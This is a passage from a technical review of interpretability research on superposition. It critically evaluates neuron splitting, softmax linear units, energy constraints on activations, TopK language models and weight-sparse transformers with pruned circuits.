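In the eight-clause experiment from the first section, Kong and colleagues added neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. To illustrate their method, suppose a single neuron mixes two clauses, A and B, of four variables each. It gives each of the eight variables a weight of 1 and has a bias of −3. If all of A's variables are true and all of B's are false, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, and the neuron correctly fires. But the total is also 1 when two variables from each clause are true, so the neuron fires even though neither clause is satisfied.

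We can now copy the neuron, keeping only A's four weights in one copy and only B's in the other, and leaving the bias at −3 in both. When two variables from each clause are true, each copy's total is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. If either clause is fully true, its copy still outputs 1. The split removes the false alarm and still uses eight incoming weights in total.

The full network has 32 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, which makes 8 × 32 + 8 = 264 weights. Splitting every neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, so there are still 256 incoming weights, but 16 outgoing weights instead of eight. Removing the eight weights closest to zero brings the total back to 264. Training then continues with the remaining connections.

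Both ways of dividing the inputs, by clause and at random, raised accuracy. To see what happened to the overlap between clauses, Kong and colleagues added up the clauses' feature capacities in networks that started with eight neurons:

| Clauses | Original network | Split by clause | Split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

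Kong and colleagues read these figures as support for the superposition hypothesis, in which too few neurons force clauses to share. But in the smaller tasks, training left clauses overlapping in the original network even though the layer had room to separate them. With three clauses and eight neurons, every clause could have had a whole dimension, for a total of 3, but the total was only 1.9. With eight clauses, it was 3.9 out of a possible 8. The layer was nearly full only when it had 32 clauses to represent. In the smaller tasks, then, the split corrected a failure of training rather than a shortage of neurons.

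Splitting at random raised the total capacity about as much as splitting by clause, except with 32 clauses, but splitting by clause gave much higher accuracy in the two-way example. (The capacity figures come from different runs. At least some of those must have used a four-way split, because the total can't exceed the number of neurons and it was 16.9.) Capacity depends on how far the clauses' directions overlap. It doesn't measure whether any single neuron is connected to all four variables of a clause, as a neuron must be to detect that clause on its own.

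Some of the measured separation is also automatic. Two copies of a neuron have no inputs in common, so their weights have a cosine similarity of zero regardless of training. With eight clauses, the average similarity between neurons fell from 0.29 to 0.15 after splitting by clause and to 0.17 after splitting at random, and part of that fall happens before further training. The share of connections that serve two or more clauses is a better measure. It was generally lower after splitting by clause, but Kong and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say the difference was not large in every network.

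### Why a random split helps

Kong and colleagues explain the success of random splits by counting collisions. In their terms, a neuron covers a clause if it is connected to all of the clause's variables. In the original network, every neuron covers every clause. Eight clauses form 28 pairs, so eight neurons give 8 × 28 = 224 cases in which one neuron covers two clauses and might mix them.

After a two-way split, each neuron has half the inputs, so it covers a given clause of four variables with a probability of about (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. It covers two given clauses only if it has all eight of their variables, and the probability of that is about (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. With 16 neurons and 28 pairs of clauses, this gives about 16 × 28/256 = 1.75 collisions. In general, splitting neurons into α parts divides the number of collisions by about α²ᵏ⁻¹ when each clause has k variables. Collisions become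 rare much faster than coverage does because a collision requires twice as many variables on the same neuron.

Some neuron must still cover each clause, though. For C clauses, the argument guarantees this with probability 1 − ε if the original network has more than

αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε)

neurons. For eight clauses, a two-way split and a 95% probability, this is 8 × ln(160), or about 41 neurons. The network in the example had eight. With 16 neurons after the split, the probability that none of them covers a given clause is about (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%, so we would expect roughly three of the eight clauses to have no neuron that can detect them alone.

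Random splitting nevertheless raised accuracy by ten points. The network presumably recognises some clauses by adding up evidence from several neurons that each receive part of the clause, which the argument doesn't account for. The collision count also measures only opportunities for mixing, since a neuron connected to every variable can learn to ignore most of them. Fewer collisions probably help, but they can't fully explain the gain at this size.

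### Image classifiers, and where the gain fades

Real images have no list of clauses to split by, so Kong and colleagues tried to identify features from the weights of small classifiers. They trained these classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers that OpenAI's CLIP model produces from images. They then grouped inputs with similar weights and kept each group together in the split. This worked no better than splitting at random. They suspect the groups didn't match the real features.

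They also tested a version in which each copy of a neuron got its own random selection of inputs, so that two copies could share some inputs and miss others entirely. These are the accuracies in percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

| Neurons before splitting | Original | Random split, no shared inputs | Random split, shared inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
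| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

Kong and colleagues conclude from the last column that adding neurons is not enough, and that the copies need separate inputs. This is right for networks of 32 neurons or more, where allowing shared inputs made the split network worse than the original, but even separate inputs gained less than a point there. With four to sixteen neurons, where splitting helps most, the version with shared inputs achieved between two thirds and all of the improvement that separate inputs gave.

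The gain also shrinks quickly with width in deeper networks, where the team widened only every other layer to avoid removing too many connections. Splitting more than doubled the accuracy of a nine-layer network with four neurons per layer, but with 16 neurons per layer it improved accuracy by 1.4% in relative terms. In a five-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, splitting raised accuracy from 13.0% to 13.9% with six neurons per layer and from 46.9% to 47.0% with 16.

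A few of the largest gains have little to do with mixing, because the original networks had not learned any concepts for splitting to separate. When the team trained the image encoder together with the classifier, some of the narrowest original networks stayed at 1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Splitting raised the accuracy of one network with eight neurons from 1% to 42.3% when the split kept groups of inputs together, and to 14.9% when the split was random.

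The width at which the gain from splitting fades also depends on the number of classes. With ten neurons, a random split added 0.8 points of accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 with 40 classes and 5.9 points on the full 100. With 25 neurons, it added 0.15 and 0.9 points. The width explanation predicts this if more classes require more features. But the classifier also has to compute its scores for all the classes from the outputs of a few neurons, and splitting gives it more outputs to work with, so accuracy could rise even if every neuron remained as mixed as before. On images, the team measured the similarity between neurons' weights, which doesn't show whether a neuron responds to one concept or several.

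Splitting can still help when neurons are plentiful. In a version of the clause task with an extra trainable layer before the classifier, it improved a network with 32 neurons for eight clauses, or four per clause, from 91.6% to about 94.5%. Like the low capacities in the original networks, this suggests that splitting also helps with overlap that training leaves for reasons other than a shortage of neurons.

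### Neurons and weights as separate quantities

Splitting makes each neuron's connections sparser, so the improvement could in principle come from the sparsity and not from the extra neurons. The image results count against this for accuracy. An eight-neuron network split into at least 16 neurons reached 65.8% accuracy, while an ordinary network with 16 neurons and about twice as many weights reached 69.7%. Fewer connections therefore lowered accuracy at the same width or more, and the split network beat the original because it had more neurons. The experiments don't show whether the same is true of mixing, because the team didn't compare the capacities of split networks with those of ordinary networks of the same final width.

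The number of neurons and the number of weights therefore both affect performance, but adding neurons helps much less without adding weights. On CIFAR-100, splitting each of 32 neurons into four gave the same accuracy as an ordinary network with about 1.2 times as many weights. A split network stores more activations, and it runs faster than an ordinary network of the same width only if the hardware can skip the missing connections. A regular pattern of missing connections that some Nvidia chips support was almost as accurate as a random one (61.7% against 61.9%).

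Accuracy gains at a fixed number of weights also don't by themselves show that neurons mix fewer concepts. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) had already widened networks in this way, leaving out connections from the start of training, and found that performance improved up to a certain width. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, also improved. Elhage and colleagues' control showed that linear networks gain nothing from superposition, so at least some of the benefit of extra width must come from something else, such as easier training.

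## Constraints on activations: toy networks, softmax linear units and energy limits

Extra neurons require more computation, so researchers have also tried to get neurons that mix fewer concepts without widening the layer. They either steer training towards such a solution or restrict the activations the layer can produce. Neither approach adds dimensions, so a layer whose neurons mix fewer concepts may still not have separated all its features. It may have dropped some or moved them somewhere the researchers didn't look.

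### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* describes small networks trained to recover features from a compressed input. Each input began as a list of 512 feature strengths. Each feature had a 1 in 64 chance of being present, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average list contained eight. A fixed matrix of random weights compressed each list into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through one layer of ReLU neurons and had to output the original 512 strengths. Because the compression happened before this layer, the researchers could change the number of neurons without changing the compression. Most runs used 1,024 neurons, two per feature.

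The team scored each neuron by presenting each feature by itself at full strength, then dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. The team counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, the network separated almost all its features without losing accuracy. In that network, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

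The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which cancel weak interference here as they did in the toy autoencoders. The team therefore started training with biases of about −1, so low that no neuron fired. Training can't adjust a layer in which nothing fires, so they also shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons became active. They stopped this halfway through training. The method produced many monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The best L1 penalty they tried did roughly as well.

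In these networks, which compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, 65 of the 1,024 neurons had positive biases and still responded to most features. Compressing the same features into 32 or 128 numbers changed the count to 33 or 130, with no change in the number of neurons. The formula for accidental sharing in *Incidental polysemanticity* depends only on the numbers of features and neurons, so its prediction of about 64 mixed neurons matches the first count by coincidence. Together, the mixed neurons add a little of each feature's reading to its output, which improves the estimate when a feature might be weakly present. This correction is almost linear, so it needs about as many neurons as the input has dimensions. The remaining mixing therefore came from the computation, and more neurons wouldn't have removed it.

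The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the networks had to output the absolute values of the features. The cleaner networks still had a lower loss than the mixed ones, but starting with a negative bias didn't always produce a cleaner network. The team also had to use a high learning rate or make the biases shrink more slowly.

#### What more neurons did

The team also varied the width, training networks with and without the negative starting bias. With 16 to 128 neurons, both versions had the same loss. With 256 to 512, the cleaner version, which started with the negative bias, had slightly higher loss. Above 512, when there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own, the cleaner version had lower loss.

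They tentatively took this as a sign that mixing compensates for having too few neurons. The results between 256 and 1,024 neurons fit that view, but those for the narrowest networks don't obviously fit it. A layer of 128 neurons can give at most a quarter of the features their own neuron, so we would expect a ban on sharing to hurt most there. Perhaps such a layer recovers so little of the input that dropping features and sharing neurons are about equally bad.

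The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising as neurons were added, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature. The team suspected that the widest networks needed more training. Some of the extra neurons also improved the output for a single feature instead of separating features. With one ReLU neuron, the output for a feature can bend only once, so it stays near zero for readings below about 0.4 and then rises in a straight line. A second neuron for the same feature adds another bend, which makes the estimate more accurate when the feature is strong.

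Each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 adds about 295,000 weights and doubles the layer's computation. The team tried to avoid this increase by leaving out connections at random from the start. Leaving out even a modest number raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same computation.

In the toy autoencoders, which had to compress features, common features got dedicated neurons and rare ones shared. The decoder had to unpack features that were already compressed, and there frequency had the opposite effect. Monosemantic neurons were most common when an average input contained about 16 features, and had almost disappeared by the time it contained 128. With 128 features squeezed into 64 numbers, the features overlap so much that a neuron can't reliably detect its own, and the network instead makes a rough estimate that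 uses every neuron for many features. Whether sparse features encourage mixing therefore depends on whether a layer has to compress them or unpack them.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to separate features in language models of up to 50 billion parameters by changing the activation function. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with far larger shares for the larger numbers. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's total by its share:

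SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose a feature gives a layer's four neurons the totals (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's softmax share is 0.95, so the output is (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread over all four neurons gives the totals (2, 2, 2, 2). Each share is then ¼, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with length 1. The feature with its own neuron loses 5% of its strength, while the spread-out one loses 75%. Strongly active neurons also suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

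With SoLU alone, the neurons looked much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The loss in performance was greatest in the largest models. To recover the performance, the researchers added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, a step that subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

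Three of the researchers judged neurons from the SoLU and ordinary models without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with one to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that increase could easily be due to chance.

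A 16-layer control model had the LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function. It scored about halfway between the other two models, so the softmax may account for only half of the improvement at that size.

#### Features hidden in weak activations

LayerNorm also allows spread-out features to persist. The SoLU turns totals of (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and totals of (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which is more than five times weaker. LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), because it removes differences in overall size. A feature that the SoLU has made very weak can therefore return to full strength if no strong feature is present at the same time.

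To look for this, Elhage and colleagues compared the texts that activate a neuron, strongly or weakly, before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found that unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after the LayerNorm. This check was informal and not blinded, but the researchers had the same impression from many other neurons.

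SoLU therefore seems to have aligned some features with neurons and moved others into weak activations, which the evaluators didn't examine. The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly when the architecture encourages those activations to look clean. Cammarata's estimate that 97% of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures has the same problem, because he counted only strong activations.

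Performance fell without LayerNorm and recovered with it, which also provided some early evidence for superposition. If the models needed features spread across neurons, suppressing those features should hurt performance, and letting them through should restore it. However, the researchers had originally added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. Those effects may also have contributed to the recovery, so the researchers rightly call the evidence circumstantial.

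### Why low activity favours one factor per neuron

Constraining activations provably separates features in a simple case. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) borrows two constraints from the brain: neurons can't have negative activity, and activity uses energy. It measures energy as each neuron's average squared activation, summed over all neurons.

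Their inputs consist of independent factors e₁, e₂ and so on, such as the position and the brightness of an object. Every factor varies between −a and a, with an average of 0 and a variance of σ². Neuron j has the activation

zⱼ = Σᵢ Mⱼᵢeᵢ + bⱼ

where Mⱼᵢ is its weight for factor i and bⱼ its bias. To keep its activation from ever becoming negative, the bias has to cancel the worst combination of factors. Since the factors are independent, that combination does occur, and the bias must be at least a Σᵢ|Mⱼᵢ|. With this smallest bias, the neuron's energy is

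σ² Σᵢ Mⱼᵢ² + a² (Σᵢ |Mⱼᵢ|)²

The left-hand part is the variance of the neuron's activation. Whittington and colleagues fixed the total variance of the layer, since otherwise the neurons could save energy by not responding to anything. Only the right-hand part can then differ between arrangements. The square of a sum of non-negative numbers is larger than the sum of their squares unless at most one of them is nonzero. So the energy is lowest when each neuron has a nonzero weight for at most one factor.

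For example, suppose two neurons represent two factors, e₁ and e₂, that are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron follows one factor, each needs a bias of 1 to keep its activation from going negative, and the total energy is about 2.7. If one neuron follows 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and the other 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, each needs a bias of 1.4, and the total energy is about 4.6. Both layers carry the same information, because one is a rotation of the other. If activations could be negative, neither layer would need a bias and both would use the same energy, so the energy limit alone wouldn't favour either.

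This argument has a gap, because a layer in which every neuron follows e₁ and none follows e₂ uses just as little energy. Fixing the total variance prevents the layer from dropping all the factors, but not from dropping some of them. A further theorem rules this out by requiring the layer to reproduce its input exactly through a linear map. It also assumes that the input mixes the factors along directions at right angles and that the total size of the map's weights is fixed. Under those conditions, the lowest-energy arrangement represents every factor, with at most one per neuron.

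The published version of that theorem was wrong because it didn't require the activations to depend linearly on the factors and required only that the map's weights be finite. A corrected version by Whittington and colleagues gives a counterexample to the old statement and adds the missing assumptions. The theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as factors. With fewer neurons, no linear map could reproduce all the factors, so the result can't show that an energy limit replaces width.

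#### Range and independence

Real factors are rarely independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for separation in linear autoencoders with these constraints. The factors must cover a wide enough range of combinations, but they don't need to be statistically independent. The two-neuron example suggests why. The bias of the neuron that follows 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ depends on the input in which e₁ is at its lowest and e₂ at its highest. That input requires the same bias whether it occurs often or rarely. If it never occurs, the mixed neuron needs a smaller bias, so mixing takes less energy.

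#### From the proof to trained networks

Whittington and colleagues trained shallow linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors, with penalties on negative activity, energy and weight size. Each neuron came to represent one factor. Removing any one penalty brought the mixing back. Without the penalty on weights, for instance, a network can shrink its activations and compensate with larger weights.

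Penalties that encouraged sparse activity didn't separate the factors. These factors vary in every input, so the data aren't sparse, which may explain why the result differs from the toy decoder's. The constraints also improved separation in autoencoders trained on Shapes3D, a set of artificial images with six underlying factors, which the autoencoders still reconstructed well.

When the inputs were cubed mixtures of the factors, the constraints separated the factors only in the later layers of a deep network. The early layers, which still had to undo the cubing, stayed mixed. We would expect this, because the theory covers only layers whose activations are linear in the factors.

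The proof also applies poorly to many current language models, because the SwiGLU neurons in models like Qwen3-32B can have strongly negative activations. Preventing this would require changing the activation function as well as adding a penalty.

### Does separation help or harm performance?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that inhibiting monosemantic neurons could improve performance, which is the opposite of what interpretability researchers want. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute this proposal in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* and trace it to comparisons between language models of different sizes.

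Those comparisons estimated monosemanticity with a proxy, the product of a neuron's bias and the length of its incoming weights. Yan and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size. If larger models were better because they had fewer monosemantic neurons, the proxy should fall steadily with size. In the Pythia family, the 410-million-parameter model did score higher than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model scored lower than the 1.4-billion one. GPT-2's two largest versions also scored higher than its medium one.

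They then looked at how individual models changed during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. In three versions of GPT-2, this raised the proxy in earlier layers and lowered it in later ones. Llama-2-7B has no biases, so they instead measured how similar its activation vectors were for different texts. Preference training made them less similar, which they call feature decorrelation.

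Finally, Yan and colleagues penalized similarity between activation vectors during preference training. Decorrelation rose further, especially late in training, and the activations varied more from neuron to neuron, which they take as a sign of sparser activity. They also report better results on preference alignment and conclude that training should encourage monosemanticity.

The experiment supports using the penalty, but it is weak evidence about monosemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that features have uncorrelated directions when neurons are monosemantic. The directions can also be uncorrelated when neurons are polysemantic, as in the rotated layer with the features "curved" and "red". Both neurons there are polysemantic, yet the activation vectors for the two features have a similarity of zero, the best possible value.

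The toy decoder provides more direct evidence because its researchers knew every feature and scored each neuron. Encouraging separation did slight harm when the network had somewhat too few neurons and helped when it had more than enough. If this carries over to language models, whether to encourage or inhibit separation should depend on how many useful features the layer has to represent.

### Hard limits on activity in language models

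In a layer with a TopK rule, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, features can't hide in weak activations, because the rule removes these before a later LayerNorm could enlarge them. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the rule to the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next. They kept 64 entries in every layer except the last two, and introduced the limit gradually over the first fifth of training. The results for their 24-layer models include two tests in which guessing would score about 25%:

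| Width of the hidden state | Active entries | Perplexity on held-out text | ARC-Easy, % correct | HellaSwag, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | All | 11.76 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 14.96 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| 2,048 | All | 9.33 | 64.1 | 37.5 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 11.63 | 32.6 | 27.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the limit does not materially harm performance, which is hard to accept given these figures. Scores held up on some other tests, such as Winogrande, but even the ordinary models scored barely above chance on those. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the limit lowered the wider model's score most of the way to chance.

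The limited model with 2,048 entries had about the same perplexity as the ordinary one with 1,024, so at this depth the limited model needed a hidden state roughly twice as wide to match the ordinary one. Doubling the width was not enough on ARC-Easy, where an ordinary model with 1,024 entries and only eight layers scored 50%. The limit was clearly not a substitute for width, because the limited narrow model was much worse than the ordinary wide one on every measure in the table.

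It is also unclear how much cleaner the entries became. Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely an entry's average activation is spread over the vocabulary. The early layers of the ordinary models scored about 9.4, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 12,000 tokens. The limited layers scored between 6 and 7, equivalent to 400 to 1,100 tokens. Setting at least 94% of the entries to zero probably produces some of this narrowing automatically, and an entry that responds to only a few tokens can still mix unrelated ones.

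They also tried to measure meaning by comparing the tokens that activate an entry most. But their score depends on whether the similarities between those tokens vary, not on whether they are high, so an entry whose tokens were all equally unrelated could get a good score. In the last two layers, where the limit didn't apply, the spread over the vocabulary rose again, so part of the broad activity may have moved there. The fall in accuracy suggests the model also lost useful features, though the limit might instead have made training harder.

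#### How much width a limit costs

Korznikov and colleagues had better results from putting the limit on MLP neurons, which they could widen without widening the hidden state. As the earlier comparison showed, their limited layers needed about eight times as many neurons to match an ordinary model's loss. They also trained models at seven widths, each with four different limits and with none, and fitted a formula to the loss of all 35:

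L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. According to this fit, cutting K from 64 to 8 at a fixed width raises the loss by about 3%, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.3 times as many neurons. Limiting activity therefore increases the need for width in these models, although the extra neurons stay inactive on most tokens and a suitable implementation could skip much of their computation.

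Under a tight limit on active neurons, some of the extra width also goes unused. With eight neurons active, 3.5% of the neurons in layers of 8,192 almost never fired. In layers of 16,384, 22.9% almost never fired, even though the team regularly gave inactive neurons new random weights during training.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the active neurons carried the computation by removing all the others in the model with 8,192 neurons per layer. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability that the model gave to its prediction, and the median was 12. The computation on these prompts therefore probably didn't depend much on features spread thinly over the MLP neurons. But features could still mix in the attention layers, which the test left intact and the limit doesn't apply to.

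## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

Limiting how many neurons are active does not limit the connections between them. In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron can read from and write to every entry of the hidden state, so training can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers in which almost every weight is exactly zero, including the weights in the attention layers. They expected this to discourage the model from spreading a concept widely, because doing so would use up connections needed elsewhere.

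### Keeping only the largest weights

The models learn to predict the next token of Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Most have eight layers and a hidden state with 2,048 entries, called channels. At each training step, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss) updates every weight, including those that are zero. The training code then keeps a fixed fraction of the weights in each matrix, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has room for two non-zero weights and the update produces 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the code keeps only 0.9 and −0.7. A zero weight can become non-zero again if a later update moves it far enough from zero to replace one of the kept weights.

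All weights can be non-zero at the start of training. The permitted number of non-zero weights, L0, then falls steadily to its target over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Because the researchers choose L0 directly, they can widen a model without adding non-zero weights.

Besides having sparse weights, these models keep only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads or writes. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much made the trade-off between loss and interpretability worse. The code also leaves every neuron at least four non-zero weights, so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would use this minimum again, because it raised the loss and may keep useless neurons active, which would make randomly chosen neurons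 look less monosemantic.

### Finding a circuit and measuring its size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform the task.

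They describe such a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single channel of the hidden state at a point where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

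To remove a node, the researchers fix its activation at its average over the training data, so it carries no information about the input. There are too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so they keep the model's weights fixed and train an on/off switch for each node to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes left on. An on/off switch has no slope to guide the updates, so they use the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the correct answer. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean.

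At about the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the model does depend on the circuit's nodes.

Counting edges favours sparse models, though. If a dense circuit has 50 neurons that read from the same 50 channels, all 2,500 connections count, however weak. In a matrix where 1% of the weights are non-zero, 50 randomly chosen neurons and 50 randomly chosen channels would have about 25 connections between them. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from the zeros alone, even if the neurons are no more specialised.

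Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, ran a replication with similar models trained on a collection of simple stories, but measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three language tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was less pronounced. So the advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges, but it varies with the task.

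### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full, and relies on an attention head. Each earlier position in the text has a key and a value. The head multiplies the keys by a query from the current position, which affects how much attention each earlier position receives. The value is the information that the earlier position passes on.

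Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. The first, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The second, a quote-type neuron, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type neuron as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the model close the string with the matching mark.

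The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few connections, a researcher could find the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

Their circuit for nested lists is harder to isolate. The model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The simplified circuit has four edges, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 neurons and attention channels and rescaled some of the remaining activations to make up for parts they considered redundant.

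Even so, this circuit led to a correct prediction about the whole model. An average gets smaller as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01, which is less than one bracket gives among 20. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is much stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before finding it in the full network.

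### Circuits that pruning can invent

Other pruned circuits don't match the network they came from. Drori changed a task about pronouns so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the ordinary pronoun task. Pruning can apparently assemble a small circuit for a task the model never learned, by choosing which nodes to remove.

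Nodes can also change their meaning when the rest of the network is pruned away. In one pruned circuit, a node was negative on women's names, but in the full model it was positive on men's names. Another node separated questions from statements only after pruning. A description of what a node does in the circuit may therefore be wrong for the full model.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, always on sentences with one man and one woman, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits had probably learned to pick the pronoun that didn't fit the second person, which works only when the genders differ.

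Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes. These results challenge the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training itself separates concepts. But the 16-fold difference depends on pruning, and Drori recommends checking whether it holds with a more faithful method.

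### What extra width does at a fixed number of weights

Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for models with different widths and values of L0. Lower is better for both measures, and they call the best achievable combinations the capability-interpretability frontier. Lowering L0 at a fixed model size made the circuits smaller but raised the loss, which moved models along the frontier. Widening the hidden state at a fixed L0, with the same number of layers, made the circuits smaller and also lowered the loss, which improved the frontier itself.

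If a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons and has 10,000 non-zero weights, there are ten per neuron. Doubling the number of channels and neurons while keeping 10,000 non-zero weights leaves five per neuron, but raises the number of positions they could occupy from one million to four million. Gao and colleagues call the wider model strictly more expressive, since it could in principle copy the narrow one and leave the extra neurons unused.

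The toy networks from earlier suggest why extra neurons also help to separate concepts. When Elhage and colleagues' network had to fit ten rare features into five neurons, it gave each feature a different pair of neurons. That takes two incoming weights per feature, or 20 in all, while ten dedicated neurons would need only ten weights. A limit on connections therefore favors dedicated neurons, but the model can only use them if it has enough neurons.

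In this experiment, width and the constraint are complements. The constraint alone gives smaller circuits but worse predictions, and more width recovers some of the lost performance. Widening a dense model without the constraint would give each neuron more connections, because every neuron reads the whole hidden state. Widening reduces the connections per neuron only if something else limits L0.

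The 16-fold comparison doesn't suggest that the constraint can replace width either. Gao and colleagues compared models with matched losses, and sparse models need much more computation to match a dense one, so the sparse model was presumably much larger in total.

Widening a model at a fixed L0 also makes each neuron's connections sparser, as in Kong and colleagues' neuron splitting, so we can't attribute the smaller circuits to width alone. But the lower loss must come from having more neurons and channels to connect, because reducing the number of connections at a fixed size made the loss worse.

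Drori's findings raise another doubt about the smaller circuits. A researcher commenting on Drori's post warned that a very large network has so many nodes that pruning can get almost any result with a small circuit, by removing nodes whose effects cancel. A wider model might then have smaller circuits only because there are more nodes to choose from when pruning.

A different measure of interpretability also supports the benefit of width, but not of weight sparsity. Gao and colleagues replaced each node's range of activations with two values, on and off, and checked how well the circuits still worked. This matters because a full explanation of a node has to cover how strongly it activates as well as when. At a fixed L0, the replacement tended to do less harm in larger models, although the results were noisy. At a fixed size, lowering L0 to make the weights sparser generally made the replacement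 do more harm.

### Why these models stay small

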